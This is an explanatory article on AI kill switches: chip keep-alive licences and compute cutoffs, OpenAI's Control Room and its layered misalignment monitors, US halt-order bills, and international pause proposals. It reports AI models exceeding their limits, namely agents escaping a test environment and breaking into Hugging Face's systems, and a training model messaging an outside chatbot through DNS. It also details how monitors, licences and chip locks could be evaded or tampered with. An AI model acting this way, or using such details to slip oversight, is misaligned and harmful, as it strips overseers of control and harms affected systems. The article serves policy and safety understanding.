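# The four meanings of an AI kill switch: compute cutoffs, in-lab shutdown, legal duties to halt models, and international pause agreements

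## What an AI kill switch would have to stop

An AI kill switch is any means of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system quickly. The phrase comes from machinery, where a kill switch, or emergency stop, is the button that halts a press or conveyor belt before it injures someone. In debates about AI, the phrase covers at least four proposals: cutting off the computing power AI runs on, stopping a model inside the company that runs it, creating legal duties and powers to halt models, and pausing the development of more capable AI through agreements between states.

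### The emergency stop in a factory

*Safety of machinery* (2015), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets the rules for emergency stops on machines. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times, override everything else the machine is doing, and hold until a person resets it by hand. The reset itself must not restart the machine. Each button controls a section of machinery that the designer fixed in advance, called its "span of control". The designer must also ensure that a worker who sees an accident coming can safely press the button without first considering what the stop will cause.

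Emergency-stop circuits also usually stop the machine when the circuit itself fails. Current runs through the button, so a broken wire halts the machine. Software engineers call this failing closed. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that safety systems in refineries and chemical plants halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Even so, the ISO standard treats the button as a supplement to guards and other protections, not a substitute for them.

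AI systems differ from factory machines on several of these points. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, who says that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, whereas for AI the switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Part of the difficulty is that the hardware behind AI systems is not on one factory floor, as a press is, but in data centres across the globe, with backup systems that preserve work through an outage (The Indian Express, 2026).

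The rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before stopping a machine applies less well to AI models. Other services come to depend on a model, and stopping it can take them down too. A worker can stop a conveyor belt without investigating first, but somebody ordering a model stopped may need more information. Feldgoise and colleagues list what that person may need to find out: where the incident comes from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

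A stopped press stays stopped until someone resets it, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can start the copy somewhere else. A press also cannot interfere with its own stop button. Researchers were already asking whether an AI system might do so in a 2016 paper about a "big red button" for learning machines.

### How a frontier model exists in the world

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. It begins as a training run, the computation that produces the model. Thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a cluster, spend weeks or months adjusting a very large set of numbers so that the model gets steadily better, at first mostly at predicting text. Developers save the numbers at intervals, so if a fault or a person interrupts the run, it can resume from the last saved point.

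Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. These weights are the trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The training cluster may fill a building, but the file fits on ordinary storage drives, and copying it leaves the original intact.

A file of weights does nothing until a company loads it into the memory of chips in a data centre. The model can then take in text or images and produce output, a process called inference. A popular model needs far more capacity than one set of chips can give, so its developer runs many identical copies, often in several data centres, and software sends each request to a copy that has room. Losing one data centre might therefore only slow the service down.

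Most users never have direct access to a model's weights. They use the model through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Every request goes to servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and whoever controls the servers can refuse it.

An agent is a model that takes actions with software tools over many steps, with little supervision. A program around the model, often called a harness, gives it a task, carries out the action specified in the model's output, such as opening a web page or running a command, and feeds back the result so that the model can choose the next step. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, described the change as a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions" in a statement quoted by CFO Dive. Inference happens on the developer's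 chips, but the harness, with its passwords and access to other systems, may run on a customer's computer. Cutting off inference prevents the agent from choosing further steps, but it doesn't stop a program the agent has already started or recall a message it has already sent.

A kill switch would also have to cover models in training, because agents can act on outside systems before they are released. During reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process reinforces whatever scores well, so an unfinished model is already producing output and using tools. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got a message out to an external chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

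Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented chips without an account with the developer, who then cannot refuse requests. Taking down the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have. Someone who stole unpublished weights would be in much the same position.

### The things that can be stopped

The smallest target is one job or one agent. At OpenAI, a job is a single piece of research work, such as a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task, as Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The company's internal stopping system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, can end one job by refusing it any further model output. The job's own code keeps running, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). AI Kill Switch, which the security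 company CrowdStrike launched in November 2026, acts on the agent itself. It terminates an agent on the customer's network, keeps it from restarting and cuts its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. The model that the agent was using continues to serve its other users.

A kill switch might instead have to stop one customer's access to a model. If a criminal is using a commercial model to write malicious software, the model may be working as it does for everyone else, and the obvious remedy is to close the account or block the network address. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, among other abilities. Suspending one account does little about a fault in the model itself, which every other account can still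 run into.

Developers can also stop a training run. The Insider reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Pausing a run delays the unfinished model, but earlier models, whose weights are already saved, can stay in service.

Stopping a whole model means ending inference on every copy the developer runs, for all customers at once. Raj notes that OpenAI has separate ways of doing this for its public services, because the infrastructure that serves outside users is more centralised than its research systems. A developer can stop only the copies it runs or can reach through a partner. Those may be all the copies of a closed model, but only a small share of the copies of an open-weight model.

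Stopping all models of a kind is a larger task still, and no one company can do it. The kind might be every model above some level of capability, every model that cost more than a given sum to train, or everything running on a certain type of chip. These categories cover different systems. A chip-level stop also shuts down harmless software, while a rule about capability has to work across competing companies and different hardware.

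The last target is the development of better models, which is spread over many organisations and several countries. Halting it means that nobody starts or continues certain training runs, and perhaps that certain research stops too. Today's models could keep running during such a halt. Switching off every copy of today's best model is a separate step, and it would not stop the training of its successor.

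Several of these targets can also be restricted without being stopped entirely. A developer can slow a model's output, switch off one of its capabilities, or move the work that depends on it to an earlier version. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists all three as measures that regulators should consider. They matter most where a hospital, a bank or a power company relies on the model and would be harmed by suddenly losing it.

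### Stopping is not deleting

Most of the measures above are interruptions, although the word "kill" suggests an end. When a company stops inference, the weights remain in storage and the model can run again as soon as somebody loads them. When a company pauses training, the last saved version remains. Similarly, the factory button stops the press but leaves it in place, and a person then decides what happens next.

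Deleting a model means erasing every copy of its weights. This is harder, since it requires knowing where all the copies are, and the only way to undo it is to train the model again. Deletion can also make it harder to find out what went wrong. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company ordered by the government to stop a model would have to preserve the weights and the records of the system's operation. An investigator could then run the same model in isolation and try to reproduce the fault. Preserved weights still have to be guarded, because someone could steal them or restart the model.

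### Four proposals under one name

The phrase spread in 2026 through a series of events. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. A Senate bill followed in September. By 10 September Scribner (2026) had reported, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, that President Trump had hinted such technology was at hand ("always have something to stop them"). Days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for a slowdown of frontier AI, rival executives backed him, and his co-founder Jack Clark suggested mandatory kill switches. On 18 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom,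 ordered a panel of experts to study the idea.

People in this debate were asking for different things. A compute cutoff, the first of the four proposals, stops AI by disabling the chips, data centres, network links or power that it needs. In Nitzberg's version, as Hall reports it, each data-centre chip would be built to work only if it received a message every minute. This is a keep-alive licence, a permission that the chip must renew regularly to keep working. It resembles the dead man's handle on a locomotive, which stops the train when the driver lets go.

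An in-lab shutdown is a developer's own means of stopping its models, including unreleased ones. OpenAI's Control Room is the clearest named example. The third proposal combines a shutdown duty and a halt order. A shutdown duty legally requires developers to be able to halt their models, and a halt order is a government's binding instruction to restrict or stop one. Lieu and Moran's bill contains both and gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue halt orders, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

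The fourth meaning is a pause agreement, in which states agree to stop or limit the development of more capable AI. Amodei's call is a mild version of this. The Indian Express reports that he wants companies in democratic countries to work together on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with China.

| Proposal | What it stops | At what point | Who gives the order | What must exist beforehand | Named proponent |
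|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cutoff | Whatever is running on the affected hardware | At the chip, data centre, network link or power supply, during training or inference | Whoever controls the hardware or the keep-alive signal | Chips that need a regular signal, or known sites and a way to disconnect them | Mark Nitzberg |
| In-lab shutdown | One developer's job, training run or model | In the company's own systems, before or after release | Company staff or an automatic monitor | A record of what is running, and a control that every request for output must pass | OpenAI |
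| Shutdown duty and halt order | A developer's model, or access to it | The duty applies before any incident; the order follows one | A government; in the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security | A statute, and a working means of stopping at the company | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran |
| Pause agreement | The development of more capable models | Before or during the next training runs | Governments acting together | Agreed limits, and a way to check that each party keeps them | Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown |

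The proposals overlap in practice. A halt order has no effect unless the company that receives it has a working shutdown mechanism, which is why the House bill combines the order with a duty to have one. Someone other than the developer may also carry out the shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues describe a range of levels at which a stop could act, from physical infrastructure to software and communications, each under the technical control of its owner. A measure at any level can be narrow or broad. For example, it could disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, or block one network address or many.

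## Cutting off chips, data centres and power

AI models run on chips, and chips need electricity, so whoever controls either one can stop a model without access to the model itself. This is the main attraction of a compute cutoff. "Compute" means computing power, and compute governance means using control over hardware to influence how people develop and use AI.

### Why hardware is the point of control

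*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest case for governing AI through compute. The paper, whose nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, compared compute with data, algorithms and trained models. Those three are information, which people can share while keeping their own copy, whereas a chip is a physical object that a buyer has to get from somebody.

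The paper describes compute as detectable, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that draw a great deal of power. It is also excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm that is already public. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. Very few companies make the chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

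These properties give more control over training than over use. A single copy of a finished model needs relatively few chips, so a regulator would struggle to find every computer running one. Control over training is also weakening. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, and that some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training compute of a model like GPT-4. Developers are also learning to spread training over distant sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models at any given time will still come from the few organisations with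 the most compute, as long as more compute keeps producing better models.

Remote disabling is one of twelve mechanisms that the paper describes as illustrations, and its authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. But the paper reached a wider public as a kill-switch proposal, under headlines such as HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*.

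### Power, cables and cloud accounts

The crudest cutoff is to disconnect a building. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall. He thinks such local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

Cutting a data centre's power stops every chip on the site, but a site with batteries and generators can keep running without its grid supply, so the order has to reach the people who run the building. Cutting its network connection isolates the model from customers and outside systems, but a training run inside the building can continue. Both measures also affect every other customer on the site. The owner can do either today, and an amendment on data centres in the UK has raised the question of when a government may order it.

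A cutoff also requires knowing which building to disconnect. Ansari reports that electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large cluster of chips, but can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. No published study gives the rate of false alarms for these methods.

Cloud providers, which rent chips to many AI developers, can be more selective. They can suspend one account, reduce its allocation of chips or refuse to run a particular model, and they already do this routinely to customers who break their terms. Their billing records, which include chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, can also help identify AI training. Ansari cites classifiers that used such signals to do so with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

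Sastry and colleagues propose that regulators decide when a cloud provider must cut off a customer, because the provider loses revenue each time it does so. A suspended customer could still move to a provider in another country, and a company that owns its chips has no provider to cut it off.

### From an "off" signal to a licence

Chips are harder to stop once they leave the manufacturer. The simplest idea is to send them a remote shutdown command, but Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send one to chips that are in unknown places, shielded and disconnected from the internet. A thief would disconnect stolen chips before the command could reach them.

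With a keep-alive licence, which the chip must keep renewing, disconnecting the chip only brings the stop closer. The arrangement fails closed.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed version for existing chips. It builds on earlier proposals for "offline licensing", so called because the chip's owner can fetch the licence and load it without the chip being online. Petrie's design puts the mechanism in firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip.

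1. **Issue.** The owner sends a regulator the identity numbers of its chips. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file for each chip containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. It then signs the file with a private key, a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.
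2. **Signature check.** When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence in memory. It checks that the file names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then permanently records the licence number, so that the owner can't use the same licence twice.
3. **Expiry.** As the chip works, the firmware subtracts clock cycles from the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.
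4. **Refusal to run.** If there is no valid licence, the chip returns an error message and performs no computation until it gets one.

A regulator therefore only has to withhold new licences to stop the chips. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last nearly eight days of continuous use on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

Other versions differ mainly in what happens when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords for a set amount of computation, after which the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. In a RAND scheme that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the same mechanism as a pause button that governments could use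 to halt large-scale AI development after the hardware is in use.

### How often the chip must ask

The length of the licence determines how fast a stop takes effect and how long a fault in the licensing system can last before it shuts down chips by mistake.

Suppose each chip requests a new licence halfway through its current one, and different chips do so at different times. In one case, the regulator stops renewing licences. In another, the licensing service breaks down by accident for three hours or two days.

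| Length of licence | Last chip stops after a deliberate halt | Effect of a three-hour breakdown | Effect of a two-day breakdown | Renewals per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | Within a minute | Every chip stops | Every chip stops | About 5.3 million |
| One hour | Within an hour | Every chip stops | Every chip stops | About 88,000 |
| One day | Within a day | None stop | Every chip stops | About 3,700 |
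| One week | Within a week | None stop | None stop | About 520 |
| Three months | Within three months | None stop | None stop | About 40 |

Nitzberg's once-a-minute signal belongs in the first row. It would stop a dangerous model almost as quickly as an in-lab shutdown, but a brief network fault would also shut down the affected chips in every hospital, bank and laboratory using them. In his 2025 paper, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore contact, by satellite or by physically carrying storage devices if necessary.

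A training run would usually stop sooner than the table suggests. Its chips share one computation, so losing a few can halt them all unless the software can drop the missing chips and continue. With day-long licences renewed every twelve hours, the first licences would expire about twelve hours after renewals ended. Servers running separate copies of a finished model would stop one by one over the following twelve hours.

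None of these designs lets a regulator recall an allowance it has already granted. If a regulator normally issues week-long licences, switching to one-minute licences in a crisis won't stop the chips quickly, because they could still have up to a week of permission left. The regulator therefore has to decide in advance how fast an emergency stop would be. Owners could delay a stop further by saving up licences, so Petrie's firmware design would let regulators demand proof that old licences have been used before issuing more.

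The hardware also limits how often licences can be renewed. To prevent reuse, the firmware design records each licence in permanent memory, and Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. That is enough for infrequent renewal but far too little for 5.3 million licences. Faster renewal would need a different method, in which the chip generates a fresh random number and the regulator signs a licence valid only for that number.

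In Petrie's designs, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power, so it also needs a licence to restart. If the licensing service failed during a power cut, a data centre could remain unable to compute after its electricity returned.

Keep-alive licences that must be renewed every few days are best suited to disabling stolen chips or enforcing an official decision that some kind of training has become too dangerous. They are too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into a computer network.

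### Building the check into the chip

Firmware depends on the security hardware around it, and someone with physical access to a chip can attack that hardware. In his 2025 paper, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block controls a simple, essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and performs it only while the block holds a valid allowance. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

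*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general device. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, through which all data and instructions would pass. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. It could also prove to outsiders, without revealing the owner's secrets, that the owner had followed the rules. States could use such proofs to verify compliance with a treaty. Depending on the arrangement, either the chip's owner alone or a group of governments acting together could change the rules.

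This design also includes a keep-alive, which would block the chip unless the guarantee processor regularly installed a firmware update, for example every three months. That interval suits changes to rules. The rule-makers could shorten it, but each chip would presumably learn of the shorter interval only when it installed the update that set it. A faster stop would need the separate operating licences that the same hardware could support.

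The guarantee processor can only check the computation. If someone uses a model to search for flaws in a computer system, the processor can't detect whether that person intends to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### What exists and what is on paper

In April 2026, Ansari rated how ready twenty hardware mechanisms were for use. The top category, "currently deployable", includes cloud providers' ability to cut off customers, physical inspection and export controls. The next category, "near-term", includes software that tracks a chip's location by measuring how long signals take to travel between the chip and servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance between the chip and each server.

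Off-switches inside the chip and remote disabling are one category lower, among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Schemes that would require several parties to approve a training run cryptographically are "speculative". Ansari notes that Sastry and colleagues called hardware-based remote enforcement "highly speculative".

Some of the features that offline licensing requires seem to exist already. According to Petrie's firmware paper, Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 checks its firmware's signature and refuses to load older versions. In 2021 Nvidia also shipped software restrictions on cryptocurrency mining. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler than those, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and deployment up to a year.

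The guarantee processor is further off. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) consider versions ranging from newly designed chips to retrofits and firmware changes. They are confident that some variant is feasible, but they expect that strong physical security could take several years and that early versions may have to compromise on it.

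### The chip bills in Congress

In 2026, the US Congress worked on several bills meant mainly to keep advanced AI chips away from China. Of these, the Chip Security Act comes closest to regulating what a chip must be able to do. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, and by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

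On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package then, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the department would study further safeguards against misuse and theft. Neither article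 describes a power to disable chips. A US lawmaker's 2025 proposal went further and would have restricted chips from starting up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*.

The other bills would not change how the chips themselves behave. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least eighteen months and give Congress more say over export rules. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies have used to get round the export rules. The department introduced its own rules on remote access in November 2026 without waiting for the bill. These rules use cloud providers' control over their customers to exclude a whole class of them in advance, rather than to stop a model in an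 emergency.

Nvidia has moved towards tracking as well, though an industry group it belongs to had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that only reads data and sends it to an Nvidia service, and gives the company's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs covered. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can use the software to see that a chip is in the wrong country but cannot switch the chip off.

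### Nvidia, China and the H20

Nvidia's refusal to build a switch dates from a dispute in the summer of 2025, when China's cyber regulator called the company in over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. In a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Within days, Nvidia published a denial by its chief security officer, David Reber, in English and Chinese.

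That post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, also argued against ever adding such features. Reber wrote that they would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and create a single point of failure in chips that run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic lights. He cited as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

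Part of this argument is about secrecy and wouldn't apply to a published licensing scheme. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want their design to be open source so that anyone can inspect it, and buyers would know about the licence before buying the chip. Sastry and colleagues would also exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing from any controls, which would exempt many of the devices on Reber's list. The parking-brake objection is harder to answer, because the mechanism works only if the owner can't override it, and publishing the design doesn't change who controls the chip.

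A mechanism for disabling chips remotely can be a single point of failure. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals, or even a misaligned AI system, could use one to attack computing infrastructure. With licences, the obvious target is the signing key. A thief who copied it could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. In a 2025 paper, Petrie suggests keeping backup copies in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. Requiring several signatures makes theft harder, but a few absent or unwilling signatories could then shut down chips, accidentally or deliberately. Requiring only a fraction of the parties to sign, such as two-thirds, reduces that risk.

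China's complaint shows that a switch can cause problems even when nobody has proved that it exists, because a government that believes another state can turn off its computers has reason to buy different ones. Ansari considers remote disabling harder politically than technically, since many states would not accept one country's control over it. Shared control is the usual answer, but nobody has yet worked out the details. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues also concede that any state able to make its own chips could leave the scheme by making them without the device.

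### Tampering and the chips already sold

Owners may also try to defeat the lock by installing altered firmware, interfering with the meter that counts clock cycles, or disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks a licence. Petrie designed his security blocks mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. A government that has physical access to the chips, and may have helped make them, would be harder to stop.

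Perfect security may be unnecessary for some purposes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation of chips as a supplement to export controls, to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Ansari suggests that hardware should make tampering evident to an inspector, as nuclear safeguards do, even if it can't prevent it. Both standards are reasonable against large-scale training, where an attacker must unlock thousands of chips, but they offer much less protection against someone who needs only enough chips to run one stolen model.

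Chips already sold are a further difficulty. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need eighteen months to four years to fully develop on-chip controls, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. The whole process would therefore take five and a half to eight years.

A firmware update could reach existing chips sooner, but their owners would have to install it. Petrie's firmware paper suggests requiring them to do so by law, or making the update a condition of warranties and favourable treatment for future purchases. Smugglers, who have no warranty, would keep the old firmware.

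Rapid growth in chip supply partly reduces the problem of older chips that work without a licence. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, the chips already in use when licensed ones went on sale would make up less than 4 per cent of that total four years later. Until they wore out, however, their owners could still use them without a licence to run today's models or train new ones of similar size.

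## Stopping a model inside the company that runs it

A developer already controls the servers on which its model runs, so an in-lab shutdown requires no new chips and no foreign government's consent. It can also be much narrower than a power cut, because the developer can end one experiment without stopping other work in the same building.

The developer also has information that outsiders lack. An electricity company can tell only that a building is drawing power, while the developer holds the model's weights, can read the reasoning the model writes before acting, and can log the tools it uses. The developer can also inspect the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it produces each piece of output.

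These advantages matter most before a model's release, when outsiders may not know it exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a research model that OpenAI kept for internal work, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report from Diario TI. A regulator who wanted to stop that model would have had to learn from OpenAI which jobs were running it.

A company that owns its servers can still be slow to stop a model. Many teams at a large laboratory run their own experiments with their own code, so somebody has to find the right job and end it. OpenAI built Control Room to find and end jobs centrally and announced it on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

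### One job in Control Room

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model to repair software. Before the experiment begins, its code registers with Control Room and requests a job ID. The registration links the job to a safety case, a written, evidence-backed argument that the work is safe enough to proceed. Raj reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Control Room records the job and returns the ID.

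To get any output, the experiment's code sends a request with the job ID to an inference engine, which is the model running on its chips. The engine first passes the ID to Control Room. If the job still has permission, the engine generates a response, such as an edit to a file, and sends it back. Later requests go through the same check.

When a researcher or an automatic monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the job ID as stopped. The experiment's code can still send requests, but when an engine checks the ID, Control Room denies permission and the engine returns no output, according to ETV Bharat. A job may use several models at once. The stop applies to every engine serving that job ID, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

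OpenAI put the check in the engines because a stop command in research code would be unreliable. Many teams write that code and change it often, and a bug in one experiment could disable the command. The engines share a small number of code paths, so the company can apply the same check to all of them. The stop then works even if the experiment's own code doesn't respond.

### The 35-second delay

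OpenAI says that all progress on a job ends within 35 seconds of a stop instruction reaching Control Room. It attributes the delay to caching, which means reusing a recent answer for a short time instead of asking again. Caching reduces the number of checks, because research jobs send a very large number of requests. But an engine that received permission just before a stop instruction can keep working until that permission expires.

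Each cached permission therefore works like a keep-alive licence that lasts about half a minute. Licences that short are easier to manage inside one company than on chips scattered around the world, because the company runs both the engines and the service that authorises them.

Control Room also fails closed. If a fault or an attacker takes it down, the engines deny every inference request until Control Room is working again. Disabling it could therefore interrupt OpenAI's research, but would not let a stopped job resume. According to CIOL, this protection already applied to research on frontier models at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI expected to extend it to the remaining research within days.

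An ordinary software fault in Control Room could halt every experiment that depends on it. OpenAI wants to reduce the 35-second delay to zero, which would make stops faster but could make the system less tolerant of faults. Cached permissions might keep an engine running through an interruption of a few seconds, but without them even a short interruption would stop work. A research laboratory can usually accept this because its interrupted training runs can resume.

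### What Control Room does not stop

Control Room covers OpenAI's research inference, including the output that models generate during training, evaluation and data processing. A reinforcement learning run depends on this output because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Once the inference engines stop producing new attempts, the run cannot make progress, even though its code is still running.

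In the earliest stage of training, the model learns to predict existing text, so the training software doesn't need to request output from an inference engine. A permission check on inference would presumably not interrupt this stage, and the company would have to stop the run another way.

The research code keeps running after the stop, which may let engineers save results or examine the job. But a stop cannot undo what an agent has already done. The July agents, for example, obtained passwords or other credentials for Hugging Face's systems. Those would have stayed valid after the agents lost access to their model, so Hugging Face would still have had to cancel them.

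Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the models that customers use through OpenAI's API. Even in research, it works only if inference runs on engines that perform the check, so OpenAI continuously searches its systems for any that do not.

### The monitors that would trigger a stop

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an instruction, after a problem has been noticed. OpenAI relies mainly on other AI models to notice problems.

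OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's activations at every token, the short unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

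OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, divides the system into four layers:

- **Activation probes** look for worrying patterns inside the model. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, which produces more false alarms. It also sends a random 5 per cent of the traffic that they do not flag to the next layer, because it is still assessing whether they can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
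- **A reviewer model** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- **Investigating agents** can read the agent's full history and run code in isolation. One looks for cases that need intervention, and another looks for behaviour that researchers should study.
- **An automated investigation**, used for sensitive work, compares the agent's history with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

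Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors more capable models more closely. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. For less capable models that still exceed GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most of this work. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its programming agent.

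The August post describes two separate 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot.

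If both steps took the full time, about an hour would pass between the first sign of trouble and the order to stop. Control Room's 35 seconds would add only about 1 per cent to that. For an agent that can take many actions in an hour, faster detection and decisions would therefore help more than eliminating the 35 seconds.

In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot, and the incident shows how long the delay between an alert and a shutdown can be. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert about 12 minutes after the relevant request, and a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run until roughly two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI explained that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which led to confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To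 Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

If the August rule for serious alerts covered this case, the team should have paused the run about two hours earlier, unless it had established that the alarm was false. Control Room partly addresses this problem by letting a monitor trigger a stop directly if the activity appears serious enough. When the monitor only raises an alert, a person must still decide whether to stop.

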